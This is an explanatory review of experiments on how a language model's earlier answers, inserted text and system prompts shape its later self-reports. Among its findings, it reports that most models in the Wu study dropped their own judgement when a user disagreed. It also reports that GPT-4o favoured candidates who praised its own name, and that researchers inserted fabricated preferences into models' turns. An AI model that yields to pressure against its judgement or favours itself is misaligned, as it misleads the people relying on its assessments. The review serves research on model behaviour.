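The order of the items seems to matter little when people take personality tests, according to a 2013 study by Schell and Oswald. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) cite that study in *CAPE* and check whether the same is true of models.

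### The same items with and without a history

Sandhan and colleagues gave seven models 120 statements, such as "You worry about things", with five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". In one condition they presented each item in a new session, and in the other they kept all earlier items and answers in the conversation. They ran each condition three times while varying one feature, such as the temperature, the order of the options or the wording of the instruction. One of their consistency measures is the share of items that received the same score in all three runs.

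This share was higher with the history in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and varied feature, and lower in 8. The table shows two of the five features.

| Model | Option order varied, items alone | Option order varied, with history | Instruction varied, items alone | Instruction varied, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 12% | 59% | 26% | 21% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45% | 91% | 53% | 33% |
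| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37% | 41% | 46% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 43% | 26% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 26% | 39% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54% | 67% | 43% | 43% |

The score measures whether answers match across three conversations, not whether the answers within one conversation are consistent. A model that picked "moderately accurate" for every item would score 100%, even though it had agreed both that it loves to daydream and that it doesn't.

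Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gain to in-context learning. When they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo more of its most recent answers, its later answers moved closer to those it gave with the full history. But earlier answers can show a model how to use the scale, such as by avoiding the extremes, as well as what kind of speaker it is, and either would make its answers more consistent.

In a further test, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo played 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had already rated. Keeping the conversation history made the answers much more consistent but only slightly more accurate. The share of identical answers rose from 35% to 51% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 35% to 48% for GPT-4-Turbo. The average error against the human ratings fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 8.21 for random answers.

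The conversation history also changed the models' self-reports. The two GPT models' personality profiles differed greatly from those in fresh sessions, but they stayed about the same whether the items came in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the traits. If particular earlier answers had caused the shift, changing which answers came first should have changed the profile, so the cause may instead be something that reordering doesn't affect, such as being partway through a long questionnaire. However, a profile averages over many items, so effects on single items could cancel out. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B were sensitive to order, especially when all the items on one trait came together.

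Sandhan and colleagues compared a full history with no history, which can't separate the effect of the earlier answers from that of the earlier questions. They would have needed a condition that kept the questions and blanked out the answers, as Kumaran and colleagues did with answers about latitudes.

One test changed only the answers, replacing every earlier one with option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", which the models normally chose for two or three of the 120 items. The two GPT models then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. This is a commitment effect on self-reports, but the models would rarely have given the inserted answers themselves.

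The test can't distinguish a model copying its earlier answers from one inferring its character from them, because C is the middle option and means the same thing on reverse-scored items. Inserting "very accurate" as the answer to statements about being tidy, and then asking about being messy, would distinguish the two.

### When the history makes answers less stable

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found that keeping the conversation history can also make self-reports vary more. They gave open models 71 items from two questionnaires, with ratings from 1 to 5, and measured how much each item's rating varied when they paraphrased the questions. Keeping the history greatly increased this variation across 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but reduced it across four larger models. An earlier paper, *LLMs and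 Personalities* (Tosato and Hegazy, 2024), also reports that including the history unexpectedly increased variation.

This result conflicts less with the consistency scores above than it seems to. With the history, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model there whose size is public, became less consistent for three of the five features, including paraphrasing. A paraphrase in a fresh session can change only the answer to its own item, but in one conversation, a changed answer also changes the text that the model reads before every later answer. Smaller models may be worse at ignoring such changes.

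Reordering the items gives a cleaner test, because the order makes no difference when each item is asked in a fresh session. Tosato and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so that the model picked its most likely answer each time, and found that reordering produced variation only when they kept the conversation history. That variation must come from the earlier part of the conversation.

Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 across 250 random orders. A model that rated itself 4 in nine out of ten orders and 5 in the other would have a standard deviation of 0.3. So the earlier part of a questionnaire modestly affects later self-reports in large models. As in CAPE, the history contained both questions and answers, so the earlier answers may account for only part of the effect.

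In the running-total experiments, models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected by errors in their history. On the questionnaires, however, models' answers varied more across runs when they reasoned, for Claude and DeepSeek models as well as smaller ones. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time, which leads it to a different rating. They ran this comparison at a temperature of 0.6, so random sampling also contributed to the variation.

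Variation in single items is a poor measure of whether a model commits to its earlier answers. Suppose a model answers ten yes/no questions about patience, each with a 50% chance of "yes". If the answers are independent, the number of yeses has a standard deviation of 1.6. If the model repeats its first answer for all the others, the total is always 0 or 10, and the standard deviation is 5. In both cases each item gets a "yes" half the time, so its variation is the same. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to compare total scores across conversations or measure how strongly answers correlate within each one. *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona* (Yuan, 2026) points out that studies relying on average scores discard these correlations.

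### Repeating a questionnaire during a conversation

Researchers can also give the same questionnaire several times in one conversation. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most conversations began with a prompt describing a person with strong, moderate or few symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the rest had no such prompt. The model talked about its working day with a neutral partner for 18 turns, and rated itself on an ADHD scale from 0 to 36 at turns 6, 12 and 18. Three language models served as observers and rated the model from the conversation alone.

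| Character | Self-rating, turn 6 | Self-rating, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Few symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No description | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

For the first two characters, the self-ratings barely changed while the observers' ratings fell. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that the portrayals may have weakened, that the conversation may have drifted to topics where symptoms were less likely to show, or that the observers may have judged longer texts differently.

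The model could have copied its ratings from turn 6 if they were still visible at turn 18, which the paper does not report. But the character description is a simpler explanation for the steady self-ratings. In one version, the model read that it frequently struggles to maintain attention, which is close to what an ADHD questionnaire asks, and it could reread this before each rating. In a separate part of the study, models rated themselves only once per conversation, so they had no earlier ratings to copy. Those playing the character with strong symptoms averaged 29.0, about the same as at turn 18.

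The conversations without a character description are more relevant here, because the model had no description to reread. The average self-rating rose by only 0.4 points, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 12.4 to 15.6 and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 16.3 to 13.8. These figures are rough, with about 20 conversations per model, but they suggest that self-ratings are less steady without a character description in the prompt.

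A researcher could test whether earlier ratings affect later ones by hiding the earlier ones and seeing whether the later ones change. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) always hid the earlier ratings. They had a model exchange a few messages on a topic such as chess or grammar, then asked each of 40 questions about personal values in a separate copy of that conversation, so that no answer could affect another.

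The topic still affected the answers. Kovač and colleagues had models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and ranked the characters on each value after each topic. For the most stable model, the rankings after different topics had an average correlation of 0.43. For two versions of GPT-3.5, the average was 0.20 or less. Stability fell further as the conversations got longer. The models are old, but the experiment shows that self-ratings can change during a conversation even when the model's earlier ratings are not in its context. A change between turn 6 and turn 18 alone therefore doesn't show a commitment effect.

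### Simulated patients

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) found that self-ratings rose during a conversation in four of five models. The models played patients from five published case reports and answered nine questions about eating. After every third answer, they filled in a questionnaire on eating disorder symptoms, scored from 0 to 6. Between the first and last questionnaire, scores rose by 0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.09 for GPT 5.4 and 0.08 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The fifth, GPT OSS, showed no significant change.

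The rises were small, partly because many scores were already near the maximum. They were largest on questions about restricting food, where Gemini's score rose from 4.90 to 5.63. They also made the portrayals less accurate, because the models with the full case descriptions already rated their patients 0.7 to 1.8 points above the published scores on average.

The three topics came in random order, so which topic came last can't explain the rise. The model filled in the questionnaires in one conversation, so it may have been able to see its earlier ratings, but copying them would have kept the scores level. A rise would be more likely if the model treated each of its own accounts of disordered eating as new evidence of how ill the patient was, even though it had invented those accounts to fit the same description. The interviewer's questions, which kept returning to urges and rules about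 food, could have had the same effect. Giving the questionnaire after nine questions about something else would help separate these explanations.

Haase and colleagues also tested four models without asking them to play a patient. Each model described a work lunch, a Friday night with pizza and leftover cake, and what it had eaten that week, and then completed the questionnaire from its "subjective experience". Observer models rated the same accounts without seeing the self-ratings.

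| Model | Self-rating | Observers' rating of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.45 | 4.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.33 | 3.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.59 | 2.01 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.17 | 1.89 |

Gemini gave itself a score typical of severe illness, although it does not eat. When the prompt described a healthy young woman instead, Gemini scored itself 0 in all 50 runs. Three of the models gave themselves ratings close to what an observer would infer from the accounts they had just written, as character inference would predict. GPT 5.4, by contrast, usually pointed out that it has no body, wrote a sample account anyway, and then scored itself 0 in 47 of 50 runs.

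But the accounts may not have caused the ratings. A model that associates questions about food with eating disorders might write a troubled account and give itself a high rating without basing the rating on the account. A researcher could test this by giving the questionnaire without the account, or after an account written by a different model. If Gemini's score fell after it read one of GPT 5.4's milder accounts, the text would be affecting the self-rating.

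### A formal test of question order

Researchers can also test the effect of question order with a formula from research on opinion polls, even when nobody knows the right answers. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. Kang gives the share who said yes.

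| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The second politician's rating moved towards the first one's. But the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both orders, 22.1% in one and 22.5% in the other. According to Kang, the same regularity holds closely across 72 sets of human data. Researchers call it the QQ equality, for "quantum question", because they derived it from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory. The test itself needs only ordinary probability:

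q = [P_AB(yes, no) + P_AB(no, yes)] − [P_BA(yes, no) + P_BA(no, yes)]

P_AB(yes, no) is the probability of answering "yes" and then "no" when question A comes first, and P_BA(yes, no) is the same probability when question B comes first. Each bracket is the probability that the two answers differ. The equality holds when q is zero.

Suppose that in fresh sessions a model says "yes" to "Are you patient?" 80% of the time and to "Are you talkative?" 40% of the time. When it gets both questions in one conversation, it answers the second by copying its first answer with probability 0.3, and otherwise answers as in a fresh session. Being asked second then lowers the rate of "yes" from 80% to 68% for patience and raises it from 40% to 52% for talkativeness. The two answers differ with probability 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.392 in either order. So q, the difference between the two orders in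 this probability, is zero, even though the order changes the rate of "yes" to each question by 12 percentage points.

Now suppose the model copies a "yes" half the time but a "no" only one time in ten. The probability that the answers differ is 0.312 if the model is asked about patience first and 0.472 if it is asked about talkativeness first, so q is −0.16. A violation can therefore be a sign that a model repeats one answer more readily than the other.

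A q of zero is less informative, because character inference also produces one when the order of the questions carries no information. Comparing many pairs of questions would help, since copying predicts a larger order effect when the two fresh-session rates are further apart. Copying at a rate of about 0.4 would reproduce the shifts for Clinton and Gore. But across the human data, the predicted relationship was almost absent (a correlation of 0.04), so people's order effects are not simple copying. Researchers could make the same comparison with models' self-reports.

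### Why near-certain answers spoil the test

Kang tried the test on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with 18 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from American opinion surveys, so the results apply to self-reports only by analogy. He inserted each possible answer to the first question in the model's turn and recorded the probabilities of its answers to the second. The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs.

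These results provide little evidence about how one answer affected the next, because in 17 of the 18 pairs the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. Telling the model to respond as a survey participant hardly helped, since seven of the eight pairs tested this way still had near-certain answers.

A model that always says "no" to both questions passes automatically, since its answers never differ. If changing the order flips one of those answers, the probability that they differ goes from 0 to 1, and q becomes 1 or −1. Small changes to the prompt can cause such flips. For one pair of questions, q was −0.01 with the ordinary prompt and −1.00 with the survey participant prompt. For the Clinton and Gore questions, swapping which answer was labeled A changed q from −0.56 to +0.92.

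A model can also pass when question order changes its answers considerably. For one pair asked in order, the model answered "yes" to both questions with probability 0.39 and "no" to both with probability 0.61. In the reverse order, it always answered "no" to both. The two answers always matched in both orders, so q was zero, even though reversing the order lowered the chance of a "yes" to each question by 39 percentage points.

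To use the test on self-reports, a researcher could first ask each question in many fresh sessions and keep only the questions to which the model gives both answers fairly often. By Feldman and Lynch's reasoning, an earlier answer should matter most for these questions, because the model has no firm answer to them. The result would then apply only to self-descriptions that vary between sessions.

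## Tests with planted statements, swapped choices and secrets never chosen

Questionnaires can rarely show that a self-report is false, so some experiments ask a model about something it never did. If the model names a secret it never picked, or defends a choice it didn't make, the researcher knows the report is unfounded and can look for what in the conversation produced it.

### A secret with nothing behind it

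Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options, with an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov wrote that reply into the model's turn, later asked which option it had chosen, and measured the probability of each answer. The probability was spread over the ten options.

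Every run of this game had the same weights and the same text up to "DONE", so the model was in the same internal state each time, whereas two people who say "done" may have different numbers in mind. If the model then answers 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference comes from random sampling of the answer. Shkolnikov uses the term deferred commitment for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed.

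The argument rules out only choices that differ between runs. If the weights favoured option 7 strongly enough, the model would name 7 every time, and we couldn't tell from identical transcripts whether it had settled on 7 before the question or worked it out afterwards. The argument also doesn't cover a model that writes private reasoning before it replies, because the reasoning may name an option, and then the runs no longer share the same text. But if the software later deletes the reasoning, the record of that choice is lost.

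Both models reliably kept to a secret choice when one existed. When the system prompt gave option 8 as the secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In a separate test, they were asked for the number listed under the option, and both got it right in all 160 cases.

Shkolnikov also let the model pick an option by random sampling and left that pick in the history. The model's later preference matched the pick in about 99% of branches, although the same starting text could have led to a different pick, and its explanations followed the pick too. Since chance decided between the options, any reason the model gave for its particular pick was made up afterwards.

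This is a very large commitment effect on a self-report, but it isn't a bias, because once the conversation records a pick, that pick is the correct answer to "Which option did you choose?" Recording a claim about a trait, such as disliking conflict, doesn't make the claim correct in the same way. The game does show that one random draw can determine a model's later reports when it has nothing else to go on.

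Shkolnikov was responding to *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Luo and colleagues had models choose a secret from ten numbers or ten named things and answer another model's yes/no questions about it. After each turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation which item it had selected. The answer changed at least once in nearly every game. With numbers, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals drift.

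According to Shkolnikov, there was no secret that could have changed. In his version of the test, the answers often changed from one check to the next when the text contained no secret, but hardly ever when it did. Luo and colleagues had also found that models stayed consistent if the prompt stated the target.

Sampling doesn't explain most of the changes, because Luo and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. The growing conversation is the more likely cause. Each "yes" or "no" rules out some of the items, so the model may name a new one to fit what it has already said. In that case, its earlier answers determine the supposed secret.

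Luo and colleagues then trained a smaller model to keep its answers close to the ones it first gave, which cut changes from 37% of turns to 14%. The training made the model's reports more consistent but didn't give it a secret to report, so consistency is poor evidence that a self-report describes anything.

### Swapped choices in people

People also explain choices they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but for three of the pairs they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. Some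 gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected.

Choice blindness extends to self-reports. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* mentions replications with people's reports of their own symptoms. In a survey described in *Depolarizing American voters*, researchers secretly moved some of each person's ratings of political candidates towards the middle of the scale, then asked about three of the altered ratings. People corrected only 12% of them, and those who did said they had made an error or changed their mind.

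Accepting a false report about themselves can also change what people report later. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) cites experiments in which false feedback altered people's preferences, political attitudes and voting intentions. It also presents evidence, partly from pupil size, that some participants detect a swap without reporting it.

### Telling models that they preferred the other response

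In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot responses, picked the better one in each pair and gave its reasons. If it had picked B, the user calmly replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A," and asked what made A stronger. The model's first answer stayed in the conversation. The model could accept or reject this claim about its own past preference, so the results concern self-reports directly.

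Wu ran two comparisons. In the control, the user said the same words with the correct letter. This tested whether a follow-up question alone would make the model switch. In the pressure condition, the user said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, but didn't misstate the model's choice.

Nine of the 15 models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Under pressure, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models. Wu left out the other two because a coding error had combined the pressure with the false claim. Most models could therefore correct a user who misreported their choice but abandoned that choice when the user disagreed with it.

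When a model did accept the false claim, it could completely contradict its earlier judgment. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first rejected response A as "unhelpful and repetitive". After the user falsely said it had chosen A, it praised A as focused and clear.

Wu then had the models give only a letter in their first answer. Four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim, and one model did better without its earlier reasons. Wu concludes that some models only compare the user's claim with the text of their earlier reasoning, while others go back to the two responses.

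But the letter was still in the history, so DeepSeek-R1 could have caught the error by reading one character. People in choice blindness experiments can check only their memory. Perhaps a model can easily treat a single letter as a mistake but has trouble praising A after a paragraph in favour of B. The reasons would then do more than the choice to keep the model to its position, which would fit the essay experiments, where the arguments seemed to matter more than the choice of side.

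Models were also more likely to accept the false claim when their first preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if a human judge had chosen differently, which is only a rough guide to how strongly the model held the preference.

Wu also ran the swap on 50 people doing a similar task, and they missed 91% of 200 swaps. The gap between people and models is hard to interpret, because the people saw only the swapped response, labeled as the one they had selected, while the models' input still included their own answer. Without that record, a model could object only on the grounds that it was unlikely to have made such a choice.

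### Recognising an inserted preference

A model faces that problem when a researcher inserts a statement into its turn, because nothing else in the conversation contradicts it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with models' self-reports of simple preferences, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions that it answered the same way in seven wordings.

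They then inserted text arguing for the opposite preference into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply, or a complete earlier turn. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference and asked it whether any of the text attributed to it had come from someone else.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged unaltered text. It often returned to its usual preference without flagging anything.

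| Location of the inserted text | Reverted without flagging it | Flagged it but kept the inserted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the reply | 12% | 28% |
| Complete earlier turn | 28% | 4% |

Complete earlier turns most closely match the inserted answers in other experiments. The published figures imply that Claude reverted in about a third of these cases (28% without flagging the text and about 5% while also flagging it). In the other two thirds, it kept a preference that it had not expressed in any of the seven wordings. This is direct evidence of a large commitment effect on self-reports, even on questions the model already answered consistently.

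However, the inserted turns contained arguments as well as a preference, so some of the effect may come from the arguments. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the same text attributed to another speaker, so their results don't show how much of the effect depends on attributing it to the model.

Whether Claude models flagged a passage depended mainly on its style, while whether they reverted to their usual answer depended mainly on which preference the passage expressed. A model may therefore revert because its weights favour its usual answer, without detecting that someone else wrote the earlier turn.

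The figure of 9% to 35% is a low estimate of how many insertions Claude can detect. Under the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of insertions in its reasoning. But when they asked models only to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned a replaced turn. So a model's failure to mention an inserted answer is only weak evidence that it has taken the answer as its own. If models discount some inserted answers, studies that use such answers may also underestimate how much a model's real answers affect it.

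Models can also be wrong about text they did write. When shown long records of coding work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim authorship of successful attempts than of failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of almost everything, including most of its own successes. Statements about authorship are also self-reports, and the ones here seem to mix recognition with judgements about who deserves credit.

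### What makes text count as the model's own

The simplest cue to authorship is the label on the turn. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same short description in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system prompt, and asked the model who had written it. The researchers supplied every text, so only the label could guide the answer. Of 25 open models, seven were clearly more likely to say they had written the text when it was in the assistant's turn. Qwen3.8-27B said so with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in that turn and at most 0.07 when it was in the user's turn or the system prompt.

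Thirteen of the 25 models internally marked text in their own turn. The other 12 did not, and none of them passed the authorship test. Ownership effects may therefore differ a great deal between models, which is another reason not to generalise from experiments on one or two of them.

The label on an inserted statement can also affect what a model does. Li and colleagues inserted a message announcing that its writer was the setter in a number game, the player who thinks of the number. Because "I am the setter" describes whoever writes it, a model should act as the setter if the message is in its own turn and guess if it is in the user's turn. Four of the six models tested with the game did this.

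When Kumaran and colleagues credited Gemma's answer to another model, Gemma's bias towards that answer disappeared. The wording of a text also matters. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read their own and each other's responses to the same 20 prompts. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own responses, which rules out the possibility that one model's writing was more predictable for all of them.

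Post-training appears to create this effect. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B was about equally uncertain regardless of who had written the text. The effect was also essentially absent in post-trained models with around two billion parameters. It was strongest when the model both wrote and read as the default assistant, and weaker when it played a pirate or another character. G. argues that the apparent self-recognition is recognition of the assistant character.

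If models are more certain when they continue their own words, their real self-descriptions may have a stronger effect on what follows than inserted ones do. But G. and Lindsey didn't measure self-descriptions, so this is only a possibility.

### Checking words against a plan

Post-trained models often settle on a topic before they write the first word of an answer, which gives them something to compare the finished answer with. In another experiment, G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, write about it, and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The model normally answered correctly that no one had. But when they replaced its internal record of the question with its record of a request to describe haggis, it wrongly reported that someone else had written the beginning.

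The same change produced false reports in all eight topics they tried. It could work even when they made it after the model had finished the answer, so the model must make the comparison only when it has to report on authorship. G. and Lindsey also found that this comparison doesn't use the internal measure of surprise that affects the model's entropy, so a model's reaction to text it didn't write can differ from its report about that text.

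Research at Anthropic, first published in 2025, found similar behaviour in Claude. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.1 typically called the word an accident when asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say it.

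Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the original sentence. Claude accepted the word as intentional more often and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Lindsey also added the pattern for a different word, to control for the disturbance itself. Adding the "bread" pattern after the inserted answer, during the question about intent, had no similar effect. The model's judgement therefore depended on its internal state before the answer, as well as on the words in the conversation.

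The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and it appeared only when Lindsey added the pattern within a certain range of the network's layers. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. The experiment also tested single words, and a model may have no comparable plan to check when it rereads a paragraph about its temperament.

The argument about identical transcripts limits what this kind of check can show. Suppose a model would answer "bread" in one run out of a thousand. In that run, the text and the model's internal state are the same as in a run where a researcher inserted "bread", so the model must be equally likely to disown the word in both cases. It can detect that an answer was improbable, but not whether the answer was sampled by chance or inserted by a researcher.

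The small OLMo model that asserted it was conscious in two of 25 runs likewise had no way to tell those assertions from identical ones inserted by a researcher. If a model later takes back an unusual self-description, it may be returning to its most likely answer rather than remembering that it never meant the first one.

### An identity supplied by someone else

A system prompt can also tell a model what it is. The self-description then comes from the developer, not from an earlier statement by the model. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested the effect of making that description false. They gave models a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and had them write one of two model names after each word.

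On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's in 98% of its answers, pairing its own with good words and Gemini's with bad ones. Through the programming interface, the figure was 53%, not a significant preference. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o didn't know which model it was without the website's system prompt, so they added a line that told it. In other runs, the line named the rival model instead. The table shows how often each model's answers favoured its real name.

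| Model and rival | Given its real name | Given the rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The false name reversed the preference in three of the four pairings and removed it in the fourth. The pattern also appeared with Kingo, a model the researchers invented. Mentioning a name wasn't enough to produce the effect. Telling the models "You are not ChatGPT" didn't make them favour ChatGPT and often strengthened their preference for the other name.

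The false identity also affected practical judgements, though only slightly. GPT-4o gave a score of 5.17 out of 7 to a job candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When the system prompt identified it as Gemini, it gave the first candidate 5.05 and the second 5.12.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't just playing a role, since telling them to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the results. This is weak evidence because a model can play ChatGPT and try to be neutral at the same time. Their better evidence is that both models linked words like "me" with good words without a system prompt. A model that links itself with good words will favour whatever name the prompt gives it.

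These results fit character inference, since the system prompt states which character is speaking and the model answers accordingly. The model's earlier answers weren't involved, so the results aren't evidence of a commitment effect. They do show that a single false line about a model's identity can change its later answers about itself, even when training might have taught it otherwise.

The researchers could also lead the same models to state a false identity. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both readily answered Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude they were. Giving them the word task with that answer still in the conversation would test whether a false identity has the same effect when the model has stated it itself.

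## Measurements inside the network of how one answer steers the next

Experiments that insert or relabel an earlier answer can show that it changes the next one, but not how. Armstrong traced the effect inside 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters. Three were base models and 19 were instruction-tuned, meaning post-training had taught them to follow instructions in a chat. He asked the models about things like chess, tomatoes and politicians, but never about themselves, so his results bear on self-reports only by analogy.

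### One changed word

Armstrong chose 120 subjects in four groups of 30 (activities, foods, animals and social groups) and wrote six yes/no questions for each group. For chess, these include whether it is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. Six questions make 30 ordered pairs, so there are 3,600 pairs in all. For each pair he measured the coupling, where ℓ is the log-odds of "yes" to the second question:

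κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | first answer "Yes") − ℓ(q₂ | first answer "No")

A negative coupling means a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely. In all but one of the models, switching the first answer changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average.

The network turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its activations. The list passes through layers (24 in the smallest model here), each of which adds to its numbers. Components called attention heads carry information from the activations of earlier tokens to those of later ones, and an earlier answer can affect a later one only through these heads. A direction is a fixed pattern that can be present in the activations to varying degrees.

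Armstrong's two conversations are identical up to the first answer, so subtracting the activations at that token isolates what the answer changed. He calls the difference the commitment direction of the question:

d(q) = h("Yes"; q) − h("No"; q)

Here h stands for the activations at the answer token after a given layer. If h had two numbers instead of thousands, it might be (5, 3) when the answer to "Is chess a sport?" is "Yes" and (3, 2) when it is "No". Subtracting the "No" values from the "Yes" values gives the direction (2, 1). The second question hasn't appeared yet, so the direction depends only on the first question.

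Armstrong compared the directions of two questions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways. For example, if "Is chess physically demanding?" has the direction (1, 2) and another question has the direction (2, 1), their similarity is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 5, or 0.8.

### A direction shared across topics

The more similar the directions of two questions, the higher their coupling tended to be. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models and was generally higher in larger ones. Armstrong used half of the subjects to choose the layer and the other half to measure the correlation, so the choice of layer didn't inflate these figures. Questions with similar wording might also have similar directions, but the correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68 after he controlled for wording and for the model's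 activations before it answered.

The correlation is weaker for answers that could realistically change. In two thirds of the pairs from instruction-tuned models, the model was at least 99% certain of its second answer when asked that question alone, so even a large shift in log-odds may make no visible difference. The average correlation was 0.75 for those pairs and 0.53 for pairs where the model was less than 90% certain. Kang recommends screening out near-certain answers before interpreting order effects, and by that standard 0.53 is the better guide.

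Armstrong then averaged the directions of many questions into one shared direction. He removed it by setting its amount to the average in ordinary text, at every token and across the layers where information from the earlier answer reaches later tokens. This left at most 15% of the coupling in any model, and at most 17% in any group of pairs sorted by confidence. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75%.

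One direction can do this for both chess and politicians, so it seems to represent that the model said "yes" more than what it said "yes" to. Two further results support this reading. When Armstrong copied parts of the "Yes" activations into the "No" conversation at a single layer, the part specific to the question reproduced at most 16% of the coupling. He also found that the coupling depended little on how strongly the first question's answer showed up along the shared direction, and much more on how that direction affected the answer to the second question.

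If self-reports worked the same way, "Yes, I dislike conflict" and "Yes, I enjoy puzzles" would have similar effects on what a model says next about disagreements. If the model were inferring its character from its earlier answer, the effects would clearly differ. But copying activations at one layer reproduced only part of the coupling between answers in most models, as little as 13% in Qwen3-32B, so information about the particular question may reach the second answer through other layers.

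### When "yes" makes "yes" less likely

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, most couplings were negative. Some negative couplings make sense. Someone who has called chess a sport is less likely to call it mainly a hobby, and someone who has called a tomato a fruit may well deny that it is a vegetable. A model that follows the meaning of its answers should show the same pattern.

Meaning can't explain the extreme cases. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model, only 12% of pairs had a positive coupling. But about 17% of Armstrong's pairs join two favourable judgements of a social group, such as that most judges are honest and that most are competent. In at least some of those pairs, then, making one favourable judgement made the model less likely to make the other. In Qwen3-0.6B, by contrast, all the couplings were positive, and switching the first answer changed the probability of the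 second "yes" by 71 percentage points on average. Calling a food a fruit therefore made this model more likely to call it a vegetable too, as plain copying predicts.

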